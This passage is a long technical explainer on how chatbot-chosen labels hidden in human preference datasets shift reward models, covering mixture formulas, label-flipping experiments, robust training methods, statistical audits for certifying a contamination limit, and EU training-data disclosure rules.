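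## How much contamination it takes to change a reward model

Suppose an auditor estimates that a chatbot chose 20% of the labels in a preference dataset. Whether the buyer should worry depends on how much a reward model trained on that dataset differs from one trained on the raters' own choices. Several methods can measure that difference, and they give very different answers.

### Four measures of a shift

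The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark, and found that as scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, results on newer benchmarks did not reliably improve. A small change in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has improved or got worse.

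The average reward margin responds sooner to bad labels, but a smaller margin isn't always harmful. If contamination halved every margin, the same response would still score highest. In reinforcement learning, smaller margins act like a stronger pull towards the model's starting behaviour, which the developer can offset by changing a setting. Smaller margins do harm when the random errors in the scores don't shrink too, because those errors then reverse more comparisons.

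The third measure is how often the order of a pair reverses, especially for contested pairs, where people are fairly evenly split. These pairs have little effect on accuracy, because even a model that ranks them correctly disagrees with many of the individual labels. But they include many questions of taste, and answering those is a large part of what the buyer is paying people to do.

The most important measure is how the system trained on the scores behaves, which is also the most expensive to test. Accuracy can't replace this test. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training chatbots with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model. The version with the highest accuracy on held-out labels, about 8 points ahead of the nearest baseline, did not write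 the best responses.

### What a reward model learns from mixed labels

Take one kind of comparison, such as a blunt, correct answer (A) against a flattering, vaguer one (B). Human raters choose A with probability p_H, and the chatbot chooses it with probability p_M. If the chatbot chose a share α of the labels, the share of labels that favour A is

$$p = (1-\alpha)\,p_H + \alpha\,p_M$$

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a margin of

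$$r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A keeps the higher score as long as p is above one half. If most people prefer A and the chatbot usually prefers B, the order reverses when α passes

$$\alpha^* = \frac{p_H - \tfrac12}{p_H - p_M}$$

The table gives this threshold for several combinations.

| People choose A | Chatbot chooses A 10% of the time | 30% of the time | 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
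| 55% | 11% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% | 33% | 67% |
| 80% | 43% | 60% | 86% |

The margin shrinks well before the order reverses. If people choose A 80% of the time and the chatbot chooses it 10% of the time, an α of 20% cuts the margin from 1.39 to 0.66. Collecting several labels for each pair and taking the majority doesn't change the α at which the order reverses, because a majority vote favours whichever response has more than half of the labels.

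Random flips behave differently. If a share f of the labels flips at random, the share favouring A becomes

$$p = \tfrac12 + (1-2f)\left(p_H - \tfrac12\right)$$

Flipping a fraction f of the labels moves the recorded preference closer to 50%, but never past it while f is below 50%. With 20% of labels flipped, a 60% human preference for A becomes 56%, so A still scores higher.

Random label flips shrink the margin faster when the preference is stronger. If people prefer one response in a pair 99% of the time, flipping 8% of the labels halves the margin. Halving it takes 22% for an 80% preference and 25% for a near-tie. Random flips should therefore halve the average margin by the time they reach 25%, in a reward model that fits its labels perfectly.

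Random flips also reduce the effective size of the dataset. On close pairs, flipping a fraction f of the labels shrinks the signal by a factor of 1 − 2f but leaves the chance variation about the same, so the dataset is about as informative as a clean one (1 − 2f)² times its size. Flipping 10% of the labels is like discarding 36% of the dataset, and flipping 20% is like discarding 64%.

### Converting α into flipped labels

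Most experiments vary the share of flipped labels instead of α. Many labels chosen by a chatbot are the same as the rater's own choice would have been, so if the two disagree on a share d of pairs, the share of labels that change is

$$\text{changed labels} = \alpha \times d$$

A realistic value for d is 35%, at which an α of 20% changes 7% of the labels. Recent models disagreed with users on about a third of comparisons on the DSArena platform, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with real human preferences about as often in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. If raters turn to a chatbot mainly for close calls, d will be nearer 50%, and the same α will change about 10% of the labels.

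The number of changed labels can be a poor measure of the harm. Suppose people choose A 60% of the time, and the auditor replaces a fifth of the labels with those of other people drawn from the same pool. Two people from this pool disagree 48% of the time, so 9.6% of the labels change, but the share favouring A stays at 60%. If the replacements come from a chatbot that chooses A only 10% of the time, 11.6% of the labels change and the preference for A disappears. The chatbot changes only slightly more labels, but most of its changes are from A to B, whereas the changes in the first case cancel out.

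### Experiments with flipped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected replies in randomly chosen pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training comparisons between chatbot replies. Wu swapped up to half of the pairs, trained reward models on the altered data, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The two models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma 2, with 2 billion. The table shows results for DeBERTa.

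| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost, in points | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model | Correlation between length and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | Not given | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% | 0.15 |

With 10% of labels swapped, the model ranked 11.3% of the pairs differently, but its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point because most of the changes cancelled out. About 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong, and 5.2% from wrong to right. Two models trained on the same clean labels would also rank some close pairs differently, so the swaps may not have caused all of the changes.

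Wu fitted curves to each model's average margin and estimated that DeBERTa's halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped and Gemma's when 32.6% were. The Gemma figure is above the 25% limit for a perfect fit. One likely reason is that a single pass through the data left the clean model's margins smaller than the labels justified, so swapping labels reduced them less. Commercial reward models are usually several times larger than Gemma 2, and Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

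As the share of swapped labels rose from zero to 50%, the model became less confident but did not learn the opposite preferences, which matches the theory of random flips. Confident correct rankings fell from 39% of test pairs to almost none, while confident wrong rankings did not increase.

To see how the damage affects behaviour, Wu used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. Wu ran this on 200 prompts, with up to 64 responses each, and scored the selected responses with a reward model trained on clean labels. Selection by a clean model raised the average score by 0.335. With half of the labels swapped, selection was no better than picking at random, which is inevitable because labels swapped half the time contain no information about which response people preferred.

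More worryingly, every corrupted reward model, including the one trained with half its labels swapped, scored its own choices higher and higher as N increased. A developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Wu also describes a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that was found only months after release, when people inspected the data by hand. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

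Wu puts the noise in HH-RLHF before any swaps at 10% to 15%, and the 50 online workers in a related experiment agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. The swaps add to this noise, so they might have a different effect on a cleaner dataset.

#### Replaced or swapped

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, report that their reward model performed as well with 25% of the labels randomly corrupted as with clean labels. The labels were on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3, and the team corrupted a quarter of them by substituting a random point on the scale. This kind of corruption differs from Wu's, so the result doesn't show that the model is more robust than Wu's models. Three of the seven points favour the opposite response, so the substitutions reversed only about 11% of all the labels and turned nearly 4% into ties. Randomly replacing 25% of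 two-way labels would have flipped 12.5% of the total.

The results are also less reassuring than that summary suggests. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model still prefers the better response when the responses differ in style.

| Labels replaced at random | Labels reversed, approximately | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
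| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

At 25% contamination, accuracy on RewardBench was 3.9 points lower than the clean model's, which may not be a clear loss. In a companion test, the team moved labels by one point on the scale, and accuracy was higher with all labels moved (0.846) than with 75% moved (0.808). Since more noise should not help, differences of up to 4 points may partly reflect chance variation between training runs. The 8.6-point drop at 50% contamination is harder to attribute to chance.

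At 50% replacement, accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons fell from 0.728 to 0.636, while accuracy on safety comparisons fell only from 0.897 to 0.878. Average accuracy can therefore understate the loss on comparisons where the right answer is least obvious.

#### More data as a remedy

Random noise averages out as a dataset grows. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large reward model in place of human raters to label up to 300,000 comparisons. In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels disagreed with the large model's scores, yet reward models trained on them chose better responses as the number of labels grew. The improvement was roughly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

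That growth is so slow that losing data makes little difference once a dataset is large. If randomly flipping 20% of the labels makes 300,000 comparisons only as useful as 108,000 clean ones, the square-root rule implies losing about 14% of the improvement made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With 7% flipped, the loss would be about 4%.

The noise in this experiment was mild, however. Aouad and colleagues drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, so most disagreements fell on close pairs, and the better response was always more likely to win. Labels from a chatbot with its own preferences break that rule, and collecting more labels at the same α only reinforces the wrong order in the reward model.

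### Flips on close pairs

If raters ask for help mostly with close calls, the changed labels will be concentrated there. Wu tested something similar by swapping 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the smallest margins or on those with the largest. Swapping labels on the smallest-margin pairs made DeBERTa rank 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model, almost as many as swapping half of all the labels at random. Swapping them on the largest-margin pairs made it rank 23% differently.

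This is strong evidence that it matters which labels are flipped, but experiments that tried to correct mislabelled pairs had mixed results. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) treats the 10% of pairs with the smallest average margins as mostly mislabelled, and reports that flipping their labels improved the reward model. Yeh and Li tried the same method on four datasets, choosing the best share to flip from 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. It lowered the quality of the trained chatbot's responses on three datasets and made almost no difference on the fourth.

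The pairs with the lowest margins may have been labelled wrongly to begin with, so flipping their labels would correct errors. Flipping 30% would also reverse many correct labels. Human errors are concentrated among low-margin pairs too, since *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Chatbot labels on low-margin pairs could therefore replace some of the best human judgements in a dataset as well as some of the worst.

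### Experiments with real model labels

Random swaps only approximate what a rater's chatbot would do. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on labels from GPT-4o, on human labels, and on mixtures of the two. They used HH-RLHF and TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of online posts. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred the trained chatbot's responses to those of the same chatbot before preference training.

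| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |

On HH-RLHF, training entirely on GPT-4o's labels produced no improvement, while on TL;DR it worked nearly as well as training on human labels. GPT-4o's accuracy was similar on the two datasets, at 74.7% and 78.8%, so the rate of disagreement does not explain why the harm was so much larger on HH-RLHF.

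The rows with random human labels have an α of about 94%, far above anything an auditor is likely to find. If the harm grew in proportion to α, an α of 20% would lower the win rate by 1.3 points on HH-RLHF and 0.2 points on TL;DR. The true loss may be smaller, because about half of the 6.5-point gap on HH-RLHF appeared between α values of 94% and 100%. But small differences between single training runs could easily be due to chance, and the experiment has no results for α between 5% and 50%, where a real audit's estimate would probably fall.

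The selected human labels did better than a fully human dataset. To choose them, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and looked for pairs where its scores strongly contradicted those labels or were nearly equal. They had people label some of those pairs, repeated the process, and used the final reward model to relabel the whole dataset. The result suggests that a few human judgements on difficult pairs can help more than many on easy ones. Some of the gain probably came from leaving out doubtful pairs along the way, which also removes human errors.

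Yeh and Li ran a more extreme test as part of their comparison of cleaning methods. They had GPT-4o score both responses in every pair, and flipped the label wherever the scores disagreed with it. As a result, every label in the new dataset was GPT-4o's choice, except for ties. In another version, they removed the disputed pairs instead. They trained a chatbot on each version, and a separate reward model scored the chatbots' responses.

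| Dataset | Original labels | Disputed labels flipped | Disputed pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 5.77 | 6.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.99 | 4.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 5.75 | 6.93 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.30 | 5.66 |

Replacing labels with GPT-4o's choices lowered the score on all four datasets, while removing the disputed pairs raised it on three. GPT-4o was therefore fairly good at finding doubtful labels but poor at correcting them.

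The loss was largest on HelpSteer2, whose labels came from people. UltraFeedback's original labels came from GPT-4, so that row compares one model's choices with another's. The scores come from a reward model with its own biases, so they only approximate what people would have thought of the responses.

Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare the responses, and its verdicts were more favourable to the chatbots trained on its own labels. These won or tied 52% to 63% of the time against chatbots trained on the original labels, though the ties make the figures hard to interpret. Using the same model as labeller and judge is also risky, because a judge can favour a system for having learned its preferences, a problem known as preference leakage. A developer who checks a contaminated reward model with the chatbot that contaminated it may therefore find nothing wrong.

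### When model labels help

Contamination can also strengthen a human preference. If people choose A 70% of the time and the chatbot chooses it 95% of the time, an α of 20% raises the share of labels for A to 75% and the margin from 0.85 to 1.10. In many comparisons one response is plainly better, and a chatbot that doesn't get tired or careless may choose it more reliably than a paid rater. The reward model's average accuracy could then rise even though it reverses the human preference on some contested pairs.

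Some of the strongest open reward models have learned mainly from labels produced by AI models. Liu and colleagues had people check a small set of comparisons. These people could consult chatbots but had to make the final judgement themselves. The team then used chatbots to label many more comparisons, showing them similar human-labelled examples each time, and used consistency checks between reward models to extend the dataset to 26 million pairs. One resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with human preferences on 70.6% of comparisons in a benchmark, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o and 67.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

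*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports a similar benefit from labels made by a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. In a small human evaluation, a chatbot trained on the probe's labels won 76.2% of comparisons against one trained on 50,000 original labels. That result used IPO, a variant of DPO. With DPO itself, the probe's labels did worse than the originals.

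These successes are weak evidence about secret contamination. Liu and colleagues selected the pairs, gave the chatbots human examples and combined several models' verdicts to reduce the bias of any one. A hurried rater who pastes two responses into a chatbot takes none of these steps.

### Errors that all point the same way

The mixture formula shows that a consistent bias does more harm than random error, and there is good evidence that chatbots have consistent biases. When Bharadwaj and colleagues varied one stylistic feature at a time, reward models and chatbot judges disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of evaluations. The models chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time. In a related analysis, the stylistic features correlated on average at +0.36 with the preferences of trained reward models and −0.12 with those of people.

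An entirely human dataset can also produce a biased reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the features were unevenly distributed between the responses people chose and those they rejected, so a reward model can learn to rely on them. Contamination would add to this existing bias.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) used a small number of human labels to adjust chatbots' judgements, which made them more accurate on every dataset tested. This is another sign that the errors are systematic, because a simple adjustment could not consistently improve accuracy if they had no pattern. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compares what models expect people to engage with to what they engage with on real platforms. It finds that models can agree well with themselves and still give too much weight to explicit logical presentation. It also reviews evidence that models favour longer answers.

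In the earlier example, people choose the flattering answer 50% of the time and chatbots choose it 80% of the time. A reward model trained on uncontaminated labels should give flattering answers no bonus. An α of 10% raises the share of labels for flattery to 53%, which gives flattering answers a bonus of log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. An α of 20% doubles the bonus to 0.24.

Training the chatbot then amplifies the bonus. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, a reward bonus of b multiplies the odds of a response by e^(b/τ), where τ controls how closely the chatbot must stay to its starting behaviour. With a τ of 0.1, a common setting, the bonus of 0.12 at an α of 10% multiplies the odds by about 3.3, so a chatbot that started out flattering users in half of its answers would do so in 77% of them. The bonus of 0.24 at an α of 20% multiplies the odds by about 11, which would raise the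 share to 92%.

Real training would not follow this calculation exactly, because reward models learn imperfectly and other qualities of a response also affect its score. But where people are indifferent and chatbots are not, any amount of contamination can create a preference. Random flips could not do this, because a 50% preference stays at 50% however many labels flip.

### Training methods that tolerate bad labels

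Developers can change the training method so that wrong labels do less damage. The mildest change is to use soft labels, which set the probability that the recorded choice is right to, say, 90%. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* reports that soft labels reduced the harm from incorrect data.

A more exact correction is possible for random flips if the developer knows how common they are. With a flip rate of c, it trains on

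$$\frac{(1-c)\,\ell - c\,\ell'}{1-2c}$$

where ℓ is the usual penalty for the recorded label and ℓ′ is the penalty for the opposite label. Averaged over the flips, this equals the penalty on clean labels. An auditor's estimate of α could supply c, since c is α × d, without anyone knowing which labels were wrong.

For a chatbot with consistent tastes, the developer could run the mixture formula backwards to recover the human preference:

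$$p_H = \frac{p - \alpha\,p_M}{1-\alpha}$$

If half of the labels favour A, α is 20% and the chatbot chooses A 10% of the time, then people choose A 60% of the time, since (0.50 − 0.02)/0.80 = 0.60. This estimate depends heavily on α, falling to 54% if α is 10% and rising to 67% if α is 30%. The developer would also need to know which chatbot the raters used and whether they used it equally often on all kinds of comparison.

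Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, propose a method that needs no estimate of the flip rate. Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to the labels that the model assigns the lowest probability, which is a problem if those labels are mistakes. A label with a probability of 5% gets a weight of 0.95, and one with a probability of 90% gets a weight of 0.10. The new method multiplies each weight by the square of the label's probability, so the weights become about 0.002 and 0.08. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that earlier robust versions of DPO limit the influence of a badly wrong label but, unlike the new method, never reduce it to zero.

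The practical gains were modest. When 40% of the labels in a multilingual conversation dataset were flipped, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained with the new method had a win rate of 63.1%, compared with 58.0% for one trained with ordinary DPO.

The method also estimates the share of flipped labels. On film-review text, its estimates were accurate when up to 20% of labels were flipped and too low above that. With 40% flipped, they ranged from 24% to 44%, depending on a setting the developer must choose. On the original HH-RLHF labels, the method estimated that about 25% were wrong, and removing the suspect pairs improved the results of several training methods. Anthropic collected that dataset before ChatGPT's release, so raters could not have copied from ChatGPT. A high estimate of label noise is therefore not evidence of a high α.

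All of this assumes that a well-trained model assigns low probability to wrong labels. It may assign higher probability to a chatbot's labels than to human ones, because the chatbot's follow a consistent pattern that a reward model can learn easily. On a contested pair, the method might then give the human labels less weight and keep the chatbot's. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes a somewhat harder test, in which labels are flipped to favour shorter responses rather than at random, but a preference for short answers is still much simpler than a chatbot's overall preferences.

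### Whether one threshold can be defended

No single value of α separates harmless from harmful contamination. The table applies each measure to the results above. The rows based on random flips were calculated assuming that the chatbot disagrees with raters on 35% of pairs and that its errors have no pattern.

| Shift | Labels flipped | α needed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa loses 0.9 points of accuracy | 10% | 29% |
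| DeBERTa's average margin halves | 16.3% | 47% |
| Gemma's average margin halves | 32.6% | 93% |
| Order reverses where people choose A 60% of the time and the chatbot 10% | Not random | 20% |
| Order reverses where people choose A 55% of the time and the chatbot 10% | Not random | 11% |
| Preference for flattery appears where people are indifferent | Not random | Anything above zero |

The first three rows probably understate the harm, because chatbots' errors have a pattern and raters may use chatbots most on close pairs. An α of 20% looks safe in those rows because it changes 7% of labels, fewer than in the mildest of Wu's tests. The last three rows assume a strong and consistent difference in taste, which won't apply to most comparisons. The number it does apply to is unknown and will change with each new chatbot.

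A buyer can still set a limit for a particular purpose by choosing a kind of comparison it cares about, measuring how often supervised people and current chatbots choose each response, and calculating the α at which the order reverses. A company building a coding assistant might find that people and chatbots agree on nearly everything it needs to know, and accept an α of 30%. A company that wants to learn how much warmth or flattery people like could find 5% too high.

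## Whether a dataset-level estimate can certify preference data

A buyer who has set a maximum for α, say 5% of sentences, still needs a rule for deciding whether a delivery meets it. The auditor can calculate a 95% upper confidence limit, a figure that falls below the true α only about one time in twenty, and pass the data only if that figure is under 5%. An estimate of 4% isn't enough on its own, because the true α could be 7% and the estimate low by chance.

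### A pass mark for a 5% limit

With thousands of sentences, the upper limit lies 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, so the data pass if

$$\hat{\alpha} + 1.645 \times \text{SE}(\hat{\alpha}) < 5\%$$

Take the marker word from the earlier examples, which appears in 2% of human sentences and 10% of model sentences, and an audit of 10,000 sentences. When α is close to zero, the standard error is

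$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98 / 10{,}000}}{0.10 - 0.02} \approx 1.75 \text{ percentage points}$$

The estimate therefore has to be below 5 − 1.645 × 1.75, or about 2.1%. The word would appear about 200 times in 10,000 human sentences, and the data pass if it appears at most 216 times. At an α of 5%, it would appear 240 times on average.

This test is hard for an honest supplier to pass. By chance alone, about 12% of datasets that contain no model text would fail, as would nearly half of those with an α of 2%. Datasets with an α of exactly 5% would pass about 6% of the time.

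The estimator is also biased upward. Liang and colleagues got estimates of 1.6% to 2.4% for conference reviews written before ChatGPT. If the one-word test had the same bias, it would fail between 40% and 57% of datasets written entirely by humans.

Missing the pass mark doesn't show that α is over 5%. That would require a lower confidence limit above 5%, which takes an estimate of at least 8.3%. The auditor should report anything between 2.1% and 8.3% as inconclusive. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, recommend that academic conferences checking for forbidden AI use also have the option of an inconclusive result. They also want each conference to choose its tolerated error rate before it sees any cases, since that is the only time it can choose honestly.

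An auditor also has to decide in advance how much text to test. If the auditor instead keeps adding sentences until the upper limit drops below 5%, with five evenly spaced checks, the chance of passing a dataset that is exactly 5% AI-written rises from about 5% to about 13%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that stay valid whenever the analyst stops, for a related problem in which people check a sample of AI-generated labels. Certification would need similar intervals.

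### What more data can fix

More text and more marker words both reduce the standard error and raise the pass mark.

| Audit | Standard error, in points | Highest passing estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One word, 10,000 sentences | 1.75 | 2.1% |
| One word, 40,000 sentences | 0.88 | 3.6% |
| One word, 100,000 sentences | 0.55 | 4.1% |
| Ten independent words, 10,000 sentences | 0.55 | 4.1% |

Nine extra words therefore help about as much as ten times the text, provided that the words occur independently. A dataset the size of HelpSteer3, with three justifications for each of about 40,000 pairs, has enough text for any of these audits.

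The table treats the human rate of 2% as exact. If the auditor measured it on 10,000 sentences from supervised raters, the standard error in the first row would rise to about 2.5 points and the pass mark would drop to 0.9%. A buyer therefore needs at least as much certified human text as audited text, and preferably several times more.

Auditing more text doesn't remove bias from the estimate. Subtracting the clean baseline helps, but it slightly overcorrects. On the ICLR mixtures, it turns a true α of 5% into an estimate of 4.6%, so even with unlimited text the rule would pass datasets with a true α of up to about 5.4%, or about 5.7% with the CoRL figures. A correction fitted to several known mixtures avoids this overcorrection.

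Uncertainty about the baseline is a bigger problem. In *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, the baselines for different groups of authors had a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points with a shared word table and 1.6 points with separate ones. Suppose the baseline for a new group of raters could differ from the average by similar amounts. With separate tables and unlimited text, the pass mark would be 5 − 1.645 × 1.6, or about 2.4 points above the baseline. With a shared table, the margin of error would be 8.6 points, so even an estimate equal to the baseline would fail.

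Raters may vary less than economists and physicists worldwide, and some of the 1.6 points is due to chance. Still, a buyer can certify a 5% limit only after measuring the baseline on people very similar to those who wrote the data.

### What an average hides

A dataset can pass easily while one part of it is badly contaminated. If a slice with 5% of the data is half model-written and the other 95% of the data is all human-written, the overall α is only 2.5%. The slice could be all the feedback in one language, or all the comparisons about medical advice. With an α of 50% in that slice, a chatbot's consistent preference can outweigh a clear human majority, so the reward model could learn to rank those responses in the wrong order.

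In an audit of 10,000 sentences, the slice would contain 500. With one marker word, its estimate would be 50% with a standard error of about 13 points. If the slice contained no AI-written text, the standard error would be about 8 points and the upper limit about 13%. An audit can therefore detect heavy AI use in a small slice, but it can't certify that the slice is free of AI-written text.

To certify every group separately at the 10,000-sentence standard, the auditor needs 10,000 sentences from each, or 200,000 for twenty groups of raters. A buyer who wanted results for every combination of ten languages and eight topics would need 800,000. Even if all twenty groups were entirely human, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one failed the one-word pass mark. Using more marker words would fix that, but not the shortage of human reference text. At the earlier figure of 17,000 justifications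 per group, twenty groups would need 340,000, nearly three times as many as HelpSteer3 contains. Most buyers will have to choose a few groups where contamination would matter most.

#### Every rater a little, or a few raters entirely

An α of 10% could mean that every rater uses a chatbot for a tenth of the work, or that one rater in ten uses it for everything. The pooled estimate is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. If every rater uses a chatbot, the task is probably too tedious or the deadlines too short, and dismissing people won't help. If only a few do, the buyer can discard their work and keep the rest.

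The auditor can often tell whether a few raters automate everything or all raters automate a little by looking at how word counts vary between raters. Suppose each rater writes 20 sentences, and the auditor counts ten marker words with the usual rates. A rater who never uses a chatbot will use these words about 4 times in total, and one who always does will use them about 20 times. If one rater in ten automates everything, the counts will average 5.6 with a standard deviation of about 5.3. If everyone automates a tenth of their sentences, the average will still be 5.6, but the standard deviation will be about 2.5. The auditor doesn't need the raters' names for this comparison. People's natural vocabularies also differ, so the right baseline is the spread among a group of supervised raters.

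Concentration also makes a certificate for one batch weaker evidence about the next. If 2 of a batch's 100 raters automate everything and all raters write equal amounts, α is 2%. Another 100 raters from the same pool have about a 5% chance of including five or more who do the same, which would put the next batch at or over the limit. An auditor certifying the supplier instead of the batch has to allow for this variation, most simply by resampling whole raters.

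### The case for auditing whole datasets

Dataset-level audits can be accurate where accusations against individuals would be unfair. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia imagine a conference with 20,000 submissions, 1% of which break its AI rules. A detector that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 160 guilty authors and 198 innocent ones. Most of the accusations would be false. But the total of 358 flags is 1.79% of submissions, and the earlier correction for a detector's errors gives

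$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1.79\% - 1\%}{80\% - 1\%} = 1.0\%$$

with a standard error of about 0.12 points. The same detector that can't fairly accuse anyone gives an almost exact figure for the whole collection. This does depend on knowing the 1% false positive rate precisely. If it were really 1.5%, the true share would be about 0.4%.

These audits also avoid surveillance, because the auditor needs only text the buyer already has. Checks on individuals often need much more, and Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia warn that a conference that logs its reviewers' keystrokes to catch cheating "has traded one governance failure for another". A buyer might still want keystroke records or trap questions, but could reserve them for batches that fail the audit. But the audits protect individuals less than they seem to. An auditor who calculates α separately for each rater is judging individuals again, and a rater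 with an unusual vocabulary could lose work over it.

Another advantage is that counting words takes almost no computing power, so an auditor can test every batch. However, paying people to write reference text under supervision is expensive, and the buyer has to repeat it as tasks and habits change.

These audits may be most useful for comparing batches and suppliers. If the estimate is two points too high for both of two suppliers, subtracting one from the other removes the error. A buyer could choose the cleaner supplier, or notice that one supplier's α had doubled since the spring, without knowing either level exactly. But the error only cancels if the suppliers' raters write alike, so a supplier that recruits in the United States could look worse than one that recruits in Russia even if both deliver purely human work. Trends can also mislead when raters switch to a new chatbot.

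### The case against relying on them

When a batch of feedback fails an audit, the buyer still doesn't know which items to remove. Researchers who test whether a developer trained a model on particular documents have the same difficulty. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that identifying specific documents takes more refined methods than showing that a collection as a whole looks unusual. The buyer can still reject the batch or pay for closer checks, but a batch-level result is much less useful once the developer has trained on the data.

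The reference text also goes out of date, and an old machine reference can make a contaminated dataset look clean. For detector tests, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia suggest addressing this by publishing a recipe instead of a fixed collection of texts. The recipe specifies the human starting material, the prompts and the kinds of AI help, so that anyone can run it again when a new model appears. Rerunning the recipe wouldn't update the human reference, which needs new human writing.

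The audit may not measure what the contract forbids. If a supplier bans AI grammar correction, its raters could break the rule in every sentence and still pass, because AI proofreading barely changes the mixture estimate. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that the rule should be set first and the test designed to detect breaches of it. For feedback, that would mean building the machine reference from text written with forbidden kinds of help and the human reference from text written with permitted kinds. Where forbidden and permitted help produce nearly identical text, no estimator based on words will work, and the buyer will have to rely on other records.

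#### Labels are harder to certify than text

The most serious objection is that reward models train on labels, and certifying the written reasons gives little evidence about who made the choices. An auditor can estimate α for labels from how often they match a chatbot's, but certifying a 5% limit this way takes a lot of labels. With the earlier match rates of 65% for human labels and 90% for copied ones, 10,000 labels to audit and 1,000 supervised labels, the standard error near zero is about 6.3 points. The upper confidence bound would be above 10% even if the estimate were zero, so no dataset with a positive estimate could pass.

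The auditor would need about 6,500 supervised labels before an estimate of zero could pass, and even then a clean dataset would pass only about half the time. Comparisons chosen to separate people from chatbots would reduce that number. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking instead at how their peer-prediction scores are distributed across all the raters in a dataset. That distribution could support a judgement about quality, but it isn't yet an estimate of α with a known error.

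#### Suppliers can prepare for a known test

A supplier that knows the marker words can delete them automatically or tell raters to avoid them. If editing cuts the example word's rate in model text from 10% to 4%, a dataset with a true α of 8% will produce an average estimate of 2%, just under the pass mark. If editing cuts the rate to 2%, the audit can't detect any amount of model text.

The buyer can keep the word list secret, draw different words for each audit, and use common words that are awkward to edit out. These measures don't stop a rater from avoiding detection by asking the chatbot to write in a casual human style. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia recommend testing detectors against people who know about them and take easy steps to avoid detection. They note that ordinary tests overstate a detector's performance most for the people it most needs to catch. Known mixtures for a feedback audit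 should also include text written to avoid detection.

Suppliers can also exploit the rule without editing any text. A supplier with a contaminated batch can mix it with clean data until the average falls below the limit. If a supplier's data are exactly at 5%, submitting ten fresh batches gives nearly a 50% chance of at least one pass. A contract can deal with both problems by fixing the batches in advance and counting every audit, including failures.

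### What standards, suppliers and developers now require

Existing rules on training data mostly cover whether AI-generated data was used, but not how much of the supposedly human data is AI-generated.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is the most detailed example. Companies that sell general-purpose AI models in the European Union must complete and publish the template. In one section, the company states whether it, or anyone acting for it, created synthetic data to train the model, such as AI feedback used in reinforcement learning. If so, it must name the models it used. In a later section, the company gives a narrative description of other sources, including data it paid people to label.

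A preference dataset that contains undisclosed chatbot labels would probably go in the second section, since the developer bought it as human data. The template does not require the exact mix of sources and has no field for a measured α. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models on the market before August 2025.

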